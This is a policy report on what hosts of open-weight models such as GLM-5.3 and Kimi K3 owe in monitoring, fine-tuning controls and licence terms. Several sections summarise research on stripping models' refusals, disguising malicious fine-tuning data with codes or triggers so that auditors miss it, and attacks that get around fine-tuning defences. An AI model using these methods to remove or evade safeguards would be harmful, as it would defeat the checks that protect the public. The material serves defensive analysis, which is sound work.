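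Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban and agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but he doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted governments to settle such questions by testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic had a commercial interest here, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

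Neither side said much about hosts. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models, and Amodei's proposals concern chip exports, distillation and testing. A duty to identify customers or keep logs is compatible with both positions, unless it is so burdensome that hosts stop offering open models.

### Will misusers run their own copy?

Anyone who wants to avoid a host's checks can download the weights and run them privately. If everyone who intended to misuse the model did this, the checks would only burden honest customers.

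In the same post, Amodei also argued that a ban on Chinese models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." That is a good argument against banning a bank or a hospital from using Kimi K3. It is a weaker argument against duties for hosts, because a bad actor can reach a model through a legitimate business. An attacker may steal a customer's API key, buy stolen access from a group like the one linked to the first Fireworks intrusion, or sign up for an app that uses the model.

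The usual reply to the objection is that running a private copy requires expensive hardware. Few criminals own machines that can run Kimi K3, so most would have to use a managed endpoint or rent hardware from a company.

This reply is much weaker for GLM-5.3. A suitable server rents for roughly $500 a day, which is not much for someone planning a profitable attack. Having to give the rental company their name may deter them, but only if the company checks it. US export rules restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which already gives American companies one reason to check names.

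Hardware costs will also matter less as compression and smaller models improve. State-backed groups can buy their own machines, and other attackers can rent from companies in countries that require no checks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

Checks by hosts are therefore most useful against people who lack the money, skill or patience to go elsewhere. They also help when the account holder has done nothing wrong, such as when someone steals their key. How many misusers would give up rather than move elsewhere is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how much inconvenience the checks are worth. Almost no state-backed groups would probably give up.

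### Privacy, and inspecting only flagged traffic

Requests to a model are the most informative records a host can keep, but also the most sensitive, because they can contain patients' notes, unreleased software and drafts of legal advice. Once a host stores them, its staff may read them, a court may demand them and an intruder may steal them. In the October breach of Fireworks, intruders reached Notion's stored chat transcripts but apparently no requests from the main service, where Fireworks doesn't store requests by default.

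Customers object to having their data stored. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June, customers could use it only if they let AWS send their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep the data for 30 days and could have people read it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed with AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had introduced the change without warning and that anyone with the right key could accept it for a whole account. AWS has since stopped sharing the data with Anthropic and now reviews it itself.

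If hosts of open models adopted similar terms, some customers would move to self-hosting, where no outsider can watch for misuse. Many of them chose an open model to keep control of their data.

The argument for storing text is that a host can't recognize every kind of misuse when it happens. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for Fable to study and block jailbreaks. When researchers discover a new jailbreak, they can search the past month's text for other people who used it. A host that stores no text can only look for uses after the discovery.

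Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a compromise for managed endpoints. Software would scan all traffic, but the host would keep and inspect a log only when a highly precise detector found signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The host could also wait for a second signal, such as a sudden jump in computing use, and ignore flagged traffic that matched a verified customer's known work.

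The detector has to be precise because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day and ten of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would flag nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would spend nearly all their review time reading innocent people's messages. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million. Requiring a second, unrelated signal that appears in 1% of the harmless cases would cut the 10,000 false flags to about 100, though it might also exclude some of the dangerous requests.

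Parts of this design already exist. AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag for OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, for up to 30 days, but keeps all traffic for Claude Fable. Microsoft's system is closer to the design because it covers open models and stores text only for human review. This design is a reasonable default for organizations hosting open models, with longer retention for administrative logs and usage metadata, which reveal much less about customers. It will still miss jailbreaks the detector doesn't recognize and harmful projects split into ordinary-looking questions.

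Goemans and colleagues are cautious about their proposal, writing that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether monitoring by cloud companies is commercially, technically and legally feasible. They also cite an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules.

The proposal helps least with rented machines. The rental company doesn't see the requests, so it can't scan them, and Goemans and colleagues think monitoring them might require advances in confidential computing. Until then, the company has only its identity checks and the pattern of chip use. Searching software for flaws takes a lot of computing, but even an attacker doing this may not use enough to stand out from other customers.

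## Limits on fine-tuning and on serving modified models

A host that has tested GLM-5.3 knows roughly which requests the model refuses. If a customer then fine-tunes it, the host is serving a different model, which may refuse much less. The customer may have intended this, or it may be a side effect of training the model for an ordinary purpose, such as assisting sales staff.

### How ordinary changes weaken refusals

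The fullest measurements of accidental weakening come from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. Three of the five datasets contained general instructions or coding tasks with helpful answers, and the other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. Each run used about 1,600 examples. The researchers then sent plainly harmful requests to every version and had another AI model judge how many each one answered.

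| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After general instructions or coding tasks | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |

These figures are for adapters rather than fully retrained models. Training all of Llama's weights on the general and coding data raised its figure to 54–84%.

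A host can't reliably predict how much harm fine-tuning will do from the type of data used. Fine-tuning on maths problems did almost no harm to most of the models, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 to 35 percentage points in OLMo-2-13B. Even runs with the same model and data but different random settings differed by up to 26 points.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They built a simple detector of harmful requests from each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138, the detector still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request. The signal weakened only where the answer begins, and it weakened most in the models that had lost the most refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weaken its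 link to the decision to refuse, perhaps because the training examples teach the model to start every reply with a helpful answer.

Merging and compression, like fine-tuning, can weaken a model's refusals. Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result may inherit weak refusals from any of them. Compression rounds the weights, which can disturb refusals and other behavior. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which each of these changes impaired safety, but researchers have tested fine-tuning far more thoroughly.

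The largest model in the Cao study has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3. Among the Qwen models, general and coding data did less damage to the 32-billion version than to the 8-billion one, which reached 23–34%. This is mildly encouraging for hosts of larger models, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

### Removing refusals on purpose

A model's size offers little protection against tampering that removes its refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help), and considered only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Those models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in preliminary tests Qwen3-32B reached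 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether extra training could remove the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the training brought refusals close to zero while the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model the size of GLM-5.3 costs more to train this way, but probably not too much for anyone who can afford to run it.

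Many people download a model that someone else has stripped of its refusals instead of removing them themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two of them were publicly available stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### What a fine-tuning service can check

Screening the training data is the most common control. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains that services run classifiers over a customer's examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content. On Azure, Microsoft stops the job if the content exceeds a set severity level, tells the customer which categories caused the failure, and doesn't charge for it.

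Screening training data catches openly harmful examples. It can't prevent the accidental weakening that Cao and colleagues measured, because the data in those cases contains nothing harmful. It also misses disguised attacks, such as datasets that teach the model to answer harmful questions in code. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on eight attacks whose training data all passed content moderation. The auditor rated the risk of each fine-tuning job. When it could read only the training data, it caught 23.1% of the malicious jobs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

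Screening also blocks some honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a dataset as unsafe even though OpenAI's own moderation tool had flagged none of the entries. Forum complaints can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Hosts can vet customers to make exceptions for those who need sensitive data. For example, a company that builds a detector for violent content has to train it on violent text. Ayala (2025) describes this problem in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Microsoft had approved Ayala's organization to change the filters on its finished models, but Azure still flagged 70 items in the organization's training data as violent and rejected the data. A host that vets a customer should apply the result to both the training data checks and the finished model's filters.

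Vetting can stop customers who have no credible reason to train on dangerous material, though how often impostors get through is unknown. It also creates delay and paperwork, which are harder on a lone researcher than on a large company. The host has to verify the customer's reason, not just ask for it. In Hadley's pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same requests came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. A model can't check such a claim, but a host can ask for an employer, a contract or a registration.

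*Testing the result before serving it* is the best protection against accidental weakening. The host can send a few hundred harmful requests to the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers. It should do this for every finished model, since the same data can produce such different results. The host needs the original as a baseline because no model refuses everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, when asked directly to carry out malicious tasks with software tools, unmodified GLM-5.2 fully refused 72%, Kimi K3 70% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59%.

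An AI judge should check a fine-tuned model's answers for refusals. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals because fine-tuning changes how a model words them.

Standard tests are much worse at finding deliberate attacks. With only a benchmark of harmful requests, Egler and colleagues' auditor caught 19.4% of the malicious jobs, again at a 1% false alarm rate. Many of the attacked models behaved well unless the request was in the right code or contained a trigger. Small amounts of harmful data are also hard to detect from a model's answers. In *CANARY* (2026), harmful medical advice showed up in answers to a set of 30 test prompts only once it made up about 7.5% of the training data.

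Combining the methods works better. An auditor that could read the data, question both models, run tests adapted to the suspected attack, and write its own code caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs. A service using it would still release about 44% of them. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Some of the false alarms had a real basis, since the harmless data had weakened the model's safeguards.

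Honest customers can also fail these tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports fine-tuning a model on a dataset and passing OpenAI's tests, then later using the same dataset and failing. According to the reply, OpenAI had updated its system to prevent this from happening again.

*Filters outside the model* keep working after fine-tuning, because the customer's training doesn't change them. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new filter with several others, setting each to flag at most 5% of safe items. The new filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. The next best caught about 66% of each. Few customers would accept a service that blocked one harmless request in twenty, so a commercial host would probably set the filter to flag fewer safe items, which would also make it catch less harmful content.

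A filter is also easy to avoid. Microsoft lets customers switch off its filter on individual endpoints that serve models from its catalogue. The filter also no longer applies once a customer downloads the derivative and runs it elsewhere.

A service that controls the training can also repair the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a defence applied during fine-tuning. In five models, training on harmful data had cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 52–92% to 3–7%, and the defence recovered 63–83% of the loss. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring the pattern behind refusals from the original model's weights to the fine-tuned model's. This approach is consistent with the finding that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

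Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one form of this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on plain harmless requests from 4.5% to 32–36%. A host that repairs a customer's model therefore has to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

*Refusing stripped derivatives* applies to hosts that let customers upload their own models. Many models with their refusals removed are easy to spot because their makers advertise the change. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face largely by keyword and counted 3,471 original models of this kind, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The same method would take a host little effort, but 30% of the search results were false hits, and an uploader can evade the search by renaming a model.

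A short test of harmful requests is more reliable, because a model stripped of its refusals answers most of them. The test could also catch honest customers whose models lost their refusals by accident, so the host should offer a repair before it rejects the upload. Rejecting every model that fails would exclude security teams that need a model that doesn't refuse, unless the host makes an exception for verified teams. A company that only rents out machines normally can't run the test.

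### Closed models have gatekeepers, open ones have hosts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers handled fine-tuning in late 2025. Some entries in the comparison are already out of date.

| Developer | Closed models customers could fine-tune in late 2025 | Position in 2026 | Open weights listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock | Bedrock still offered fine-tuning of Claude in May | None |
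| OpenAI | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Closed to new customers since May, ending in January 2027 | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Five Gemini models, through Vertex AI | Vertex AI still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in May | Gemma |
| Z.ai | None listed | GLM-5.3 has succeeded the listed GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.6 |

The May entries for Anthropic and Google come from the software company Tessl, whose blog doesn't name the models. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off those who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

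The developer of a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it, and Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for an old, small model. The developer can also test the fine-tuned model and keep its weights on machines the developer controls or licenses. OpenAI could close fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 to new customers, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss because it has released the weights. The institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for every developer that had released weights.

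Hosts of open models set their own rules, which vary widely. Microsoft supplies filters for many of the models in its catalogue but lets customers turn them off. Venice.ai advertises its models' lack of refusals as a feature. 10a Labs found that Venice had commissioned a modified version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests in a censorship test. Venice sells an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens and also offers a version of Z.ai's small GLM 4.7 Flash with refusals removed.

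As OpenAI withdraws from fine-tuning, some of its customers will probably move to open models, which anyone can still fine-tune. The organizations hosting those models would then have to make decisions that OpenAI used to make.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The most promising research tries to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge during training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI classifier selected which of them to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

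The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models still did poorly on questions about it, and their other abilities were intact. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a defence they had added after training. The encyclopedia result may be the most useful one for a host, since most of its customers fine-tune on harmless data.

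The test is a limited measure of security. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $90 at GMI Cloud's rate of $2.60 an hour per chip for similar chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could afford more, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, because the datasets and tests they relied on had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

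A host should also not assume that a filtered model is safe once it has tools. The filtered models answered well when the request included a passage with the missing facts, so a host that connects one to a search engine may restore the information the developer removed. A second defence reduced this problem, but no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

The result also may not extend beyond biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They consider hacking an open question because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so it is hard to say how well Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro will prevent a determined customer from fine-tuning the model to hack.

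Defences that developers add after training have done worse. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks. The published version of one defence had also cut a model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes attacks that get around such defences without any fine-tuning. These attacks succeeded 16–96% of the time against models whose defences had previously failed in fewer than 10% of cases.

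These defences may still be useful inside a fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One defence, adjusted for that attack, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model with the same defence still scored 0.41. A service can create roughly those conditions by capping the length of training and screening the data, but it cannot impose them on someone who has their own copy of the weights.

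Few developers tell hosts how their models behave after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that assessing an open model's worst-case risk requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

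### Should a commercial host sell the modification?

Some argue that a host's restrictions protect very little, because anyone can modify the same weights elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to places where nobody can monitor them. Gomes also points out that fine-tuning has removed safeguards from closed models, so this weakness isn't unique to open ones.

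The spread of stripped models supports this view. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each one 2.4 times on average, so removing the original hardly affects supply. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies made from its files still circulate. After a tool released in late 2025 automated the stripping process, output rose from about 89 new models a month to 338. The most common sizes, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, run on a laptop, so a host's refusal barely inconveniences people who want to use them.

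Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace activity is less direct, because it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots rather than customers whom a fine-tuning service has turned away. Gomes also expects monitored cloud services to keep more activity auditable, which is a stronger argument for supervising fine-tuning than for allowing it without restriction.

The opposing view is that a business isn't justified in selling a dangerous modification just because a determined person could make it at home. Hadley wants hosting companies to investigate customers who use models without refusals at scale. Hadley's main worry is a frontier model without refusals, hosted for anyone with an account. Kimi K3 is too large for nearly all individuals to run, but a commercial host could give them access to a version with its refusals removed.

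The best evidence for this side is that convenience seems to matter more than supply. 10a Labs found that new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the surge in stripped models, when Ollama was making such models easy to install. Managed endpoints are even easier to use. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the 1,643 applications, and it labeled a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy.

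The case for declining to sell a model with its refusals removed is therefore weak for an 8-billion-parameter model and much stronger for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A host that declines to sell such a version of either can't keep it from a well-funded group, but it can avoid giving it to everyone else. EU law may not settle whether hosts should decline, because, as Gomes notes, removing refusals takes far too little computing to trigger the law's duties for downstream modifiers.

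## Duties written into model licences and hosting contracts

Where no statute sets a host's duties, the developer can still set them in the licence. Copying a file normally requires the copyright owner's permission, which a licence gives on conditions. A host that breaks a condition may lose that permission, and the developer could then sue for copyright infringement. If the host accepted the licence as a contract, the developer could also sue for breach of contract.

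A court might decide that nobody owns the copyright in the weights, because copyright protects what people create and a training run computes the weights automatically. The code and documentation in the same download are easier to protect.

### Why MIT and Apache 2.0 ask so little

Many open models use one of two standard software licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. The MIT wording, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces, lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices with every copy. A host could serve an MIT-licensed model with no password, filter or log and still comply with the licence.

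Apache 2.0 adds terms on patents and requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed, which helps a little with provenance. A company that serves the model only through a managed endpoint distributes no files, so the marking rule doesn't affect it. Both licences also disclaim any warranty, so a host that downloads a backdoored model can't use the licence to claim compensation from the developer.

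*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a reversal in how developers license open models. In 2025, many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 after DeepSeek chose MIT for its R1 model. In 2026, Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers began adding restrictions. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and its predecessors under MIT but wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3.

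### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

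Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them improved even more. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on real software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 76.5 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

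The same article gives a reason to doubt the alarm. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The result offers limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, however, because that model scores much higher than Kimi K3 on the benchmark.

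Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. According to Hugging Face's record, the *GLM-5.3* repository was created the same day.

The new licence covers only the larger model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters, is under the MIT licence, as both noze and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page confirm.

### The GLM-5.3 licence, clause by clause

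The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's total revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

noze summarizes the definition of model as a service. It means giving third parties access to a running model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Managed endpoints and fine-tuning services both fit. The definition excludes end-user products that build the model into specific features, such as a button that summarizes a document. It also excludes merely relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because it is an end-user product but lets people type whatever they like.

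A cloud company that sells access only to other models still runs a model-as-a-service business, so it needs the review before it uses GLM-5.3 "for any commercial purpose". Commercial use probably includes letting its own programmers write code with the model. The review requirement also covers derivatives, so the company can't avoid it by using a volunteer's compressed copy. One such copy, incoai's *GLM-5.3-NVFP4*, is listed under the GLM-5.3 licence.

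The revenue test counts everything the group earns, not just its income from AI. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales and a small subsidiary that sells model access would exceed the threshold. As Brand and Lambert point out, the licence doesn't define "affiliates", and its Chinese version uses 关联方 ("related parties"), a term that Chinese law does define, so the two versions may cover different companies. This could matter to Fireworks, because one of its investors, NVIDIA, earns far more than $10 billion a year. A minority stake doesn't normally make two companies affiliates in an American contract, but a host with a large investor should ask Z.ai before relying on that.

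The company must pass the review, and Z.ai decides its scope and method, limited only by the requirement to do so "reasonably". The condition contains no criteria, deadline or right of appeal. It also doesn't require a new review after the host changes its systems, or specify what happens to a service already running when the group's revenue crosses $10 billion.

### Four organizations under two licences

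The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July, uses nearly the same definition as Z.ai's licence and the same two exclusions. Its revenue threshold is $20 million, one five-hundredth of Z.ai's, and a company above it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot instead of a security review.

| Organization | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) serving the model | Security review | Separate agreement |
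| Specialist inference company with $200 million in revenue | No review, unless a large company counts as its affiliate | Separate agreement |
| Bank running its own copy for staff | No review, unless the bank or an affiliate sells access to models | No agreement |
| Reseller that only relays requests | No review | No agreement, but possibly a duty to display the model's name |

A bank that earns far more than $10 billion may still need no review to run a model for its own staff, because that isn't model as a service. It could need one if a technology subsidiary runs GLM-5.3 for the bank's sister companies, since the licence might treat those companies as third parties.

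Moonshot's licence is clearer about such cases because it exempts internal use. The exemption ends as soon as the model's outputs become available to third parties, so a bank that sends customers letters drafted by Kimi K3 is no longer using the model purely internally. The bank still needs no agreement if it doesn't sell access to models, but any commercial product that uses the model must prominently show the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

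The relay exclusion applies most simply to a reseller with no other model business. The reseller never holds a copy of the weights, and the company that runs them has to meet the licence's terms. Under Kimi K3's licence, a large reseller may still have to display the model's name, unless its requests go to Moonshot or a Moonshot-certified partner.

It is less clear whether a hyperscaler that relays requests to another host needs a review. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.3* page offers GLM-5.3 to Azure customers, but the model runs on Fireworks' machines and customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. Relaying these requests doesn't count as model as a service, but Microsoft already has a model-as-a-service business because it runs other models for customers itself. Its revenue is also far above $10 billion. Whether it needs a review therefore depends on whether passing requests to Fireworks counts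 as "using the Software". Microsoft could reasonably argue that only Fireworks uses it. The page doesn't mention a review.

### Security terms and commercial terms

Most conditions in current licences protect the developer's income or reputation.

| Condition | Where it appears | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep copyright notices | MIT, Apache 2.0, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | Credit |
| Mark changed files | Apache 2.0 | Credit, with some help for provenance |
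| Display the model's name | Kimi K3 | Publicity |
| Sign a separate agreement above a revenue threshold | Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 | Income |
| Avoid prohibited uses | MiniMax M3 | Depends on the use |
| Pass a security review | GLM-5.3 | Disputed |

Moonshot's terms have become stricter as its models have improved. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) recalls that the K2 licence of July 2025 added only the display rule to the MIT licence. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

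The reason for such a term seems to be money. Most customers can't afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they use it through a cloud company, which could otherwise keep all the revenue. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot wants a share of revenue from large American cloud companies and has signed similar deals with smaller platforms. BestHub, a site for software developers, blames the stricter Chinese licences on cloud companies that sold cheap coding subscriptions built on other companies' open models.

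Moonshot's public licence contains no security duty beyond a general requirement to obey the law. Moonshot could improve security by using its separate commercial agreements to require licensees to report breaches promptly or check their customers. Those agreements are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

The purpose of Z.ai's review is less clear. Z.ai can reasonably present it as a safety measure, since the company had just delayed releasing the weights over the model's hacking ability, and a hyperscaler could offer that ability to more people than any other kind of host. The condition requires a security review and doesn't mention a fee or a share of revenue.

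The $10 billion revenue threshold is a poor measure of risk. Hyperscalers generally have larger security teams than specialist hosts such as Fireworks, which intruders breached twice in October. A host of Fireworks' size needs no review, and neither does a self-hosted copy that nobody outside can monitor. The threshold does identify the companies best able to undercut Z.ai's own service. Z.ai controls the review, so it could also use the process to negotiate payment. Some American cloud companies may leave the model out of their catalogues rather than show their defences to a Chinese competitor.

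Z.ai's choice of companies fits the commercial explanation better, though it may have had both aims. Its requests in an actual review would be better evidence. Questions about customer checks, filters and monitoring would support the security explanation, while a demand for a revenue share would undermine it. A hyperscaler that wants to avoid the review can offer GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3-Flash, which are both still under the MIT licence.

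### Passing duties on to customers

A host's own contracts usually contain more rules about misuse than the model's licence does. A customer opening an account accepts the host's acceptable-use terms, which typically forbid uses such as fraud and malware. The terms may also make the customer responsible for what its own users do. Under such terms, if a software company builds an app on a managed endpoint and one of the app's users asks for ransomware, the host can hold the software company responsible even though the host has no agreement with the user.

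Z.ai's *Terms of Use* for its own service forbid breaking into networks, stealing data and spreading malicious programs, but the GLM-5.3 licence contains no such list. Someone who uses the model to write malware therefore breaks Z.ai's terms only if they do it on Z.ai's service. On another company's endpoint, they break that company's terms, if any apply. Someone who hosts the model themselves may have no contract to break, although the criminal law still applies.

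Hosts also pass on commercial restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company, makes its customers responsible for following special terms when they use Moonshot's models. Customers may not build a competing product with the models or their outputs, remove copyright notices, or authorize anyone else to do either. These terms protect Moonshot's business and do little to prevent attacks.

Other terms make customers responsible for checking compliance, as when Microsoft leaves customers who use GLM-5.3 through Fireworks to decide whether data sharing between Microsoft and Fireworks meets their own compliance rules. A hospital that misses this term might wrongly assume that Azure's usual promises about where data stays still apply.

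A customer has to read the host's terms as well as the licence, because the same model can come with different duties depending on where it is obtained. GLM-5.3-Flash is under the MIT licence alone when downloaded from Z.ai's repository, but a download from NVIDIA's catalogue also falls under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement. Customers also need to check the host's terms on retaining requests and on fine-tuning.

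### What a developer or host can enforce

Termination is the most practical remedy for a host because the host can suspend an account within minutes, without first proving a loss in court. The customer may move to another host, but it loses the service and any derivative it can't download. The host must notice the misuse before it can act, so an acceptable-use policy without monitoring depends largely on customers' honesty.

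A developer has less control over a host that serves published weights. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot can switch off the host's copy, so either would have to threaten legal action. That threat is credible against a hyperscaler, which advertises its models in a public catalogue, has money to pay damages and wants to avoid a public dispute. Most hyperscalers would probably negotiate or remove the model before the case went to court.

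Smaller hosts are harder to pursue. Moonshot's licence doesn't give the company a right to audit a host's accounts, and a private company with $25 million in revenue might not publish them. The licence also names no court or governing law, so the parties could also dispute where to sue. However, anyone who opens the product can see if its label is missing.

Z.ai would also find a contract claim harder to win because its repository is not gated. People can download the model without giving their names or clicking to accept the licence, so a host might argue that it never agreed to the terms. That argument would be weak if the host's lawyers had read the licence, and it would not defeat a copyright claim, because without the licence the host would have no permission to copy the files.

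Damages are another problem. Moonshot could estimate the revenue share it lost when a host failed to sign an agreement, but Z.ai would find it much harder to estimate its loss when a host skips a security review and nothing goes wrong. If an attacker uses the service to harm someone, the victim normally can't enforce the licence's terms because they aren't a party to it.

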